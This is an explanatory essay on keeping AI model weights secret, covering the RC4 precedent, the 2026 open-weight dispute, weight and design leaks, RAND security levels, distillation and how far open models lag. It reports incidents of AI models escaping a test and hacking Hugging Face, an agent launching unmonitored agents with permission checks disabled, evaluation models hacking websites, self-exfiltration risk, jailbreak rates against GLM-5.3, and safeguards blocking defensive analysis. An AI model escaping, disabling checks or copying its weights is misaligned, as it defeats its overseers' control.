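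A developer could act on all of this without publishing its weights. It could publish its threat model, explain its safeguards, reward people who report flaws and give outside testers access. Hall, Mundahl and Park say their subject is transparency, not the security of AI systems, and that their approach does not demand "every last detail". They also note that companies use publicly tested ciphers inside products whose wider design stays secret.

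Their most relevant point about weights is that an untrained model is not enough for studying a model's properties. An analyst with RC4's code can choose keys and generate as much keystream as they need, but an analyst with only a model's architecture cannot check the model for bias or memorised personal data, because both arise in training. This is a good reason to let some researchers work with the weights, but a weaker one for letting everyone download them.

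Hall, Mundahl and Park concede that AI differs from computer security in several ways. A cipher's design is separate from its users' private data, but a model's weights can contain traces of its training data, so publishing even part of the weights risks exposing that data. Reporting a flaw is also more complicated. Someone who finds that a model has memorised private records might need to tell the developer, the owner of the records or the people described in them, and their interests may conflict.

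Another difference involves metrics, the scores that developers train a model to improve. Once people know which score matters, they can game it, and it stops being a good measure. Hiding the score makes this harder but leaves outsiders with an incomplete picture of the system. The three know of no good parallel in security research. Spam filters and fraud detection come fairly close, since both work less well against people who know exactly what these systems look for.

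A dispute in August 2026 suggests a way to handle this. The White House had refused to publish its framework for testing AI models before release. Transformer reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, argued that there might be good reason to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction resembles the one between key and design, since officials can replace test questions that leak, but the public cannot judge the programme without knowing its rules.

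Hall, Mundahl and Park see only "limited parallels" on misuse. Security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging because the functions that criminals use also protect dissidents and journalists. A capable model also has many honest uses, but it might give people skills they lack, whereas encryption mainly hides what they do. The three acknowledge that fears of an existential risk from AI have no counterpart in security, and they mention a suggestion by Sam Marks, an AI researcher, that biosecurity may be a better comparison because it also deals with vulnerabilities that are hard to fix.

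Their case study of anonymisation also counts against applying the software lesson to weights. Companies and public bodies released data about people's internet searches, film choices and schooling after removing the names, and researchers then showed they could identify individuals in it. Publishing the methods and the attacks on them was useful because it taught the field that none of the methods was perfect. The harm came from releasing the data, which nobody could undo, and in this comparison the weights are closer to the data.

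Publishing weights also helps defenders less than publishing a cipher does. RC4's code shows an expert what the cipher does at every step, but researchers can only partly interpret a model's weights. Nobel and colleagues compare the problem to taking a cake apart to find the recipe. Their example is a model that overuses the word "delve", possibly because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Without that data, outsiders can notice the habit but can only guess at its cause.

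Nobel and colleagues still think open weights have safety benefits. Anyone can probe an open model and publish the results, while the makers of closed models decide who may examine them and how closely.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

This argument became a public dispute in July 2026, amid reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline.

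In much of the letter, the signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. On security, they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In their view, open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

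An incident earlier that month supports the point about defenders. Two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first used Anthropic's Claude models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack like launching one. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai then provided valuable help. Developers of closed models could relax their safeguards for trusted defenders, but those defenders would still need a company's permission during an emergency.

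Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter three days later in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter's economic case, but argued that open weights could be riskier than closed ones because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release.

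The signatories acknowledge that last point in their letter, writing that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The disagreement is over who gains more from wide access. Amodei doubted that it necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, or that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

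Open-source software is a good precedent for flaws that harm the user. A company wants the security hole in its web server repaired, and a hospital wants its open-weight model's mistakes fixed. The precedent is poor for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model without safeguards will never install an update that restores them. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that the developer of a closed model can respond to a new way around its safeguards by changing the model for everyone.

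The balance also depends on the kind of attack. In cybersecurity, a defender with a capable model can find and fix some of the flaws in their own software before an attack, which supports the letter's argument. That argument is weaker in biology, the example Amodei chose. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme.

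Amodei presented this as a worry, not an established fact. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed an older closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, for its potential to enable chemical or biological catastrophes. According to the Center for AI Safety, it judged the risk "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of weapon, and low but substantially uncertain for new kinds. Neither judgement shows what a stronger model could do with its safeguards removed.

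Amodei proposed mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The results would show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He admitted that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement. David Sacks, a technology investor, objected that a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that he predicted queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap in the competition with China.

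Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests do not help to decide between them. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells chips that people use to run open models. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although their businesses depend on closed models.

A company cannot take back weights it has published, which does favour caution about when to release them. If it keeps them secret today, it can still publish them next year, when it has tested the model and defenders have had time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly as the evidence for its safety improves. American policy seemed to be moving in the opposite direction in August 2026, when the White House framework reportedly exempted open-weight models from testing, although officials were said to be reconsidering.

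Secrecy also has drawbacks, even inside a company. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes that restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and that dividing up knowledge of models and algorithms leaves fewer "eyeballs" on them. He also raises the possibility that a company is hacked and the public never finds out.

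Such a theft could be worse than publication, because attackers may get the model while most defenders do not know they need to prepare. When a developer publishes its weights, defenders and researchers get them on the same day as attackers. The case for keeping weights secret therefore depends heavily on whether companies can do so.

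## How well do AI companies keep their weights and designs secret?

RC4's design stayed out of public view for seven years, although customers could buy the cipher in a $450 toolkit. Closed AI models have barely existed that long. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an early large language model, in June 2020. By December 2026, neither its weights nor those of any later closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had appeared in public.

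These figures include only leaks that became public. A foreign intelligence service could have worked out the RC4 algorithm years before the anonymous post without telling anyone, and a thief who wanted a model's weights for private use would also have reason to keep the theft secret.

### Weights that have leaked

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for them and accepted a noncommercial licence. Within about a week someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the weights. Meta had already published the architecture, so the leak did not expose it. The company kept giving researchers access, and that July it put the next version, Llama 2, online for the public.

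In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file contained only a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mistral had put a hidden mark in the copy, which helps a developer recognise its own work.

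In October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold access to an image generator, and stole its software and model weights, which were soon circulating online. NovelAI had adapted its generator from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, so the stolen weights added only the company's extra training to what was already public.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Meta and Mistral had given their weights to outsiders before those weights leaked, and NovelAI had only the security of a start-up.

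### Leaks of designs, code and conversations

Companies have had less success keeping secret how they build their models. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and no customer data had gone missing.

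OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in March 2023. Four months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the details, including a total of about 1.8 trillion weights. OpenAI never confirmed them. In 1994, Eric Rescorla checked the alleged RC4 code within four days by comparing its output with that of a licensed copy. Nobody could check the alleged GPT-4 architecture this way, because an architecture without its trained weights produces no meaningful output to compare.

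In May 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying company documents to a personal account. The thousands of pages he copied described the chips and software of the supercomputers that train and run Google's AI models, but did not contain the models' weights. Google did not notice until late 2023. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

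Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026. A release included a file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines of readable code. Customers already had the program on their computers in a form that was hard to read, so the mistake was rather like RSA shipping its source code with the object code. The code revealed how the assistant works and some features that Anthropic had not yet launched. The models behind the assistant run on servers, and the file did not contain their weights.

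On 9 October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone could pick up design ideas more easily than weights, since reading a trillion weights aloud at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a researcher can pass one on in a sentence or two.

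Later that month the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The incident is awkward even on Anthropic's account, because the intruder at OpenAI in 2023 had also found design details in internal messages.

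In an earlier incident, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's models but not the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, reports that the key worked for several models. These included Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had not released to the public, and the contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of discovering the breach, which would have been impossible if they had copied the weights.

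### Would a theft come to light?

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and doesn't disrupt the service. If a foreign state had copied a leading model last year, there might be no public evidence of it.

An AI company might not know that its own weights or designs had been copied. Anthropic's risk report, as retold by ai.rud.is, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic discovered these agents because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. An agent that only copied files would not have caused that disruption.

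In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes another lapse. Models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and on three occasions they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review of old records. Nothing suggests that either lapse exposed weights, and a company is more likely to notice a huge transfer from a closely guarded machine than odd behaviour in a test. But both lapses weaken any argument that Anthropic would surely have noticed such a transfer.

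Companies that detect an intrusion may not disclose it. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it about 15 months later, from a newspaper.

The lack of any known theft from the leading companies over several years still suggests that ordinary criminals have not stolen their weights. A criminal would want to sell the weights or show them off, as happened with NovelAI's, and a developer could easily recognise a marked copy like Mistral's. An intelligence service would probably run a stolen model in private, so the lack of known thefts is very little evidence about whether states have succeeded.

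### RAND's five security levels

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues defines the five security levels usually used to judge how well a company protects its weights. Each level describes the most capable attacker a developer could probably stop. The report measures attackers' capability roughly by their numbers, time and money.

| Security level | The attacker it should stop | What such an attacker can spend on one operation |
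|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking service on a routine operation | A hundred people, about a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

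The attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between level 3 and level 5. The top figure is plausible, since Brundage cites reports that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, cost around a billion dollars. States also have advantages that a crime syndicate cannot buy, including legal power over companies in their own territory and agents who can take a job at the target.

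A developer reaches a given security level only by blocking every practical route to the weights. The RAND report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company of one of the report's co-authors. The attacks range from stealing passwords to bribing staff and tampering with hardware, and the RAND team estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. A company with excellent software security could still be at level 2 if a criminal could bribe an engineer to copy the weights.

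The scale dates from 2024, and AI has since changed what attackers can do on a small budget. Cathedral's agents took less than half a day to get into Anthropic's business systems. If agents can do much of the work of a skilled team, an attacker with a level 2 budget may have some of the abilities that RAND assigned to level 3. A company could then fall to a lower level on the scale without weakening its defences.

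### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

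Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because outsiders cannot easily find out who may approve a copy of the weights, or how quickly an alarm reaches someone who can act on it. But outsiders may overlook weaknesses as well as strengths, so the true level could be lower than they estimate. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, another specialist gave a slightly higher estimate, guessing that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving solidly into level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4.

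The dispute concerns level 3. Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about state attackers. In an appendix to its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company measures the security of its weights against its own standard, ASL-3, which it first applied to a model in May 2025. The standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers.

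RAND's level 3 covers insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones, which may explain why an assessor would place Anthropic just below level 3. The exclusion is a serious omission because the cases at Google and OpenAI both involved employees.

Anthropic has recommended a higher security standard for the industry than it meets itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company wants developers to protect their weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive, citing RAND's security level 4. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants all companies to be required to do. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it.

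Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons summarised on ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computers from different suppliers, some with weaker security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Theft also becomes more attractive as Anthropic gets better at blocking other ways to obtain a model without safeguards, such as opening accounts under false names or training a copy on the model's answers.

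### Few copies, few people, narrow exits

Hardly anyone who uses a model needs a copy of its weights. Even most of the developer's own researchers can work by sending it inputs. Brundage considers this the best reason for optimism about keeping weights secret. Billions of people rely on the master keys used to verify the identity of websites, but very few ever handle those keys, and their owners routinely keep them safe. He thinks companies could guard weights similarly.

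Nevo and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers gather all copies of their weights on a few closely watched systems and give fewer people access. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls along these lines. Two people must approve access to the weights. Only approved programs may run on the protected machines, staff identify themselves with physical security keys, and users of the most powerful accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic also divides its network into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot move freely into the next, and monitors for unusual activity.

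Another control limits how much data can leave a company's servers, which works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A server writing 10,000 words a second, at about six bytes a word, would take more than a year to send out as much data as a 2-terabyte set of weights. A limit set a little above normal traffic would therefore hardly affect customers but would greatly slow a thief. A company with thousands of servers also has to watch their combined traffic, since many small transfers add up.

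These controls do not depend on secrecy. A rule that two people must approve every copy, for example, satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because it still works when the thief knows about it. Anthropic removed the caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of its report and did not indicate which six. It has good reason not to advertise its weak points, but if the missing passages describe gaps an attacker could exploit, the company is relying partly on obscurity until it closes them.

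Running models on computers with no internet connection would protect them better. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* expressed doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October the company had built prototypes of isolated environments, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and had done less work on the physical security to go with them. It planned to start running some models in isolation soon. It also aims to complete most of a long list of ordinary security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models most worth stealing may exist before those defences are ready.

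The delay is partly a choice, because stricter security can hinder research. Brundage argues that a company could not accept a measure that halved its research speed or annoyed its researchers enough that they left for a competitor. Requiring government security clearances, a standard method for protecting military secrets, would exclude many of the foreign scientists American companies depend on. Multiplier's *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the companies' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. It also reports that the SL5 Task Force is working to turn RAND's top security level into a standard that companies could adopt.

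Neuberger's proposal for a legal requirement would ease this problem, because American companies would not fall behind domestic rivals by spending more on security, though they could still fall behind foreign ones. Brundage suggests that governments pay for some of the research, since every developer needs similar tools. One candidate is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted even from the people who run the machine. When he wrote, it did not yet work at the scale of a large commercial model.

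Secrecy inside a company also means fewer "eyeballs" on a problem, as Brundage put it, and so fewer people to spot mistakes. An outsider can help, as Finney did with RC4's key setup. Similarly, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic let in one outsider and published neither its weights nor the details of the system, so it could get some of the benefit of outside review without giving up much secrecy.

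Companies are also hiring people who know how spies work. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The head of the intelligence firm Strider said in the same outlet that foreign spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

### The ways out for RC4 and for weights

RC4 probably leaked when someone reverse engineered a customer's copy of the software. Customers of a closed model never receive a copy of it, so closed weights are much safer from this kind of leak than RC4 was.

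Whenever a developer gives someone else a copy of its weights, the recipient could leak it, as Mistral found. Anthropic and other developers also run closed models in the data centres of cloud companies, so the secrecy of the weights depends partly on those companies' staff and security. These partners are few and have far more to lose than the buyer of a $450 toolkit, but each one adds people and machines that an attacker could target.

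The other theory about RC4 was that a licensee with the source code had broken a nondisclosure agreement. Similarly, a disloyal or blackmailed employee of an AI developer or its partner could leak a closed model. If that theory is right, contracts failed to protect RC4, and they would not deter a foreign agent. An AI company can also require a second person's approval, limit outgoing data, and restrict access to a small group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people could use Anthropic's models through its platforms for human feedback. They could send inputs and read outputs without needing access to the weights.

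Weights also face threats that hardly mattered for RC4. Nobody needed to break into RSA to get the cipher, because buying it was easier. An attacker who wants closed weights has to break in or recruit an insider, and a state may be willing to work at that for years.

A model might also copy its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. Anthropic's risk report lists this "self-exfiltration" among eight ways a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks it would probably catch a current model attempting this. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models, which will be more capable and will probably do more of the work of running its systems.

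## What can outsiders learn or rebuild without the weights?

A company's secret can lose much of its value even if its weights never leak. Outsiders can pay to use a closed model, then study its answers for clues about the weights or use them to train another model. They can also work out the developer's methods independently.

Outsiders could learn far less from RC4's output than they can from a model's answers. A cipher's keystream is meant to look random, while customers pay for a model's answers because they are informative.

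### What the answers reveal about the weights

Outsiders have recovered a small part of commercial models' weights through ordinary paid access. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of Ada and Babbage, two small OpenAI models, for under $20. They also learned the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. Width is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each piece of text, and it roughly indicates the model's total size. For under $200 they found the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

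The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. OpenAI and Google let customers see and adjust some of these scores, which revealed more than either company intended. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, got OpenAI's approval before extracting its layers, and deleted the data afterwards. Both companies then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

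OpenAI asked the team not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. Within days, Matthew Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California, working independently, published an estimate of about 4,096.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, whose dimensions are public, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version it is only 0.4%. Nobody can run a model with the last layer alone, and its width is only one detail of the architecture.

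Later in 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* described what researchers had extracted from language models as "isolated components", including the last layer and the rule a model uses to pick its next word from its scores for the possible words. The paper's own results are theoretical and concern much simpler models. These findings don't rule out a fuller recovery, but companies that want to copy a closed model have a more practical option.

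### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong model, the teacher, to many questions and trains another model, the student, to answer similarly. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that big AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and most people in the field consider that legitimate.

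The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in an April memo to federal agencies. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

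That September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They wrote that since at least late 2024 the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies had made millions of requests, many of them through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies thought that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing.

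Limits on outgoing data help protect weights but do little against distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted produced a 1,000-word answer, the answers would take up about 96 gigabytes, a twentieth of the size of a 2-terabyte set of weights. They would also leave the company's servers as ordinary traffic, spread over thousands of accounts.

The advisory is good evidence that the agencies believe large-scale distillation took place, but some of its details conflict. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025, and Claude 3.7, which came out a month after the first version of R1. DeepSeek released later versions of both its models, so the agencies may have got the period wrong.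 But readers cannot tell from the list how much the original R1 relied on American models.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Many people took that figure for the full cost of the model, but DeepSeek had described it in its technical report as the cost of the final training run for V3, excluding earlier research and experiments.

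DeepSeek had answered part of the accusation before the advisory came out. When its researchers published R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, they denied training it on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some copying may have happened indirectly. The reply does not cover the other five companies.

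The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling could then get worse answers without knowing why.

Developers can also hide some of a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from the full reasoning than from the answer alone. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This protection can fail. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that the security firm Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

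### What a distilled model gains and lacks

DeepSeek's original January 2025 paper on R1 reports a test of how much a student model can gain from a teacher. The company trained a model with 32 billion weights, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It also trained a Qwen model of the same size without a teacher, by letting it practise on problems and rewarding correct answers. It then tested the models on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students.

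| Model | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen, trained by practice alone | 47.0% |

The student got most of the way to its teacher's score and did far better than the model trained without a teacher. But DeepSeek had advantages that an outsider would lack. It could use R1's full reasoning and generate as many examples as it liked. It also started with a capable model that Alibaba had trained at great expense. An outsider without such a model would have to build or download one before distillation could help much.

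The student does not get the teacher's weights, and it may have a different architecture. It learns mainly from the teacher's answers to its developer's questions, so a company that collects mostly answers about programming should expect the largest gains in programming. The developer also doesn't learn how the teacher was made, which matters if it wants to build a better model. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time.

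There is some evidence that open-weight models look better on familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum post, found them four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, but eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks with private questions. Distillation could explain the difference if developers collected answers to questions like those in the public tests. But they could also have trained on the public tests without distilling anything, so the comparison doesn't show whether distillation caused the difference.

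A distilled model may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Filters and monitoring stay on the teacher's servers, and a developer who only wants the teacher's skills doesn't need to copy its refusals. Anthropic made this argument when it accused the three companies.

Anthropic researchers later tested GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, one of the companies in the advisory. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The result also does not show that distillation caused the weak safeguards, because Z.ai could have trained its model to refuse more often whatever data it used. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight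 model, so users could have removed stronger refusal training anyway.

### Finding the same method independently

A competitor may not need the answers at all, because it may discover the same method independently. This has happened in cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept it secret. In 1977 Rivest, who designed RC4 ten years later, found essentially the same method with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, and they published it. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, 20 years after the method had become public.

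The training method behind OpenAI's o1-preview stayed secret for about four months. Released on 12 September 2024, o1-preview was the company's first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the method, but it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a program rewards the good ones. It also reported that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each problem. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

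On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model. In the simplest experiment, the researchers gave DeepSeek's V3 model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout, and showed it no worked solutions. The model began to write longer reasoning and check its own steps, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained V3 on several thousand examples of clear reasoning, mainly because the experimental model's reasoning was hard to read.

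The best evidence that DeepSeek found the method independently comes from OpenAI, which had an incentive to deny it. OpenAI's chief research officer wrote that month that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Both statements can be true, since a company can discover a training method itself and still use a competitor's answers as data. Researchers elsewhere soon got similar effects in small models on simple puzzles, which shows that the method works without OpenAI's help.

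OpenAI has confirmed only that it and DeepSeek used some of the same ideas, and the rest of OpenAI's method may have been different or better. DeepSeek did not need to match that method exactly, because its customers only cared whether R1 could solve their problems.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out. OpenAI's o1-preview had been released exactly 130 days before R1. Raschka measures such a lag by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

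On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average on its general index since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis by Barry, put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model it tested.

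| What the estimate measures | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
| General ability, best model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, best American model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
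| Private benchmarks, 2026 (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

These figures show how soon the public can download a model that does about as well as a closed one on certain tests. The AI company's secrets may come out before or after that. A developer may reach the same score with another method and never learn how the closed model works.

Raschka also counts the delay from a closed model's public release, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it three months after the release, the company had that ability seven months before the public could download it.

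The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed. The lag will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Open models that are three months behind closed ones may still be behind three months later, because the closed models will have improved by then. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". A company can therefore stay ahead for years even if each of its advances remains exclusive for only a few months.

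Other closed developers can catch up too, and the gap does not account for them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied not far behind. All three companies keep their weights secret from one another, but none was the only one to reach that level of ability.

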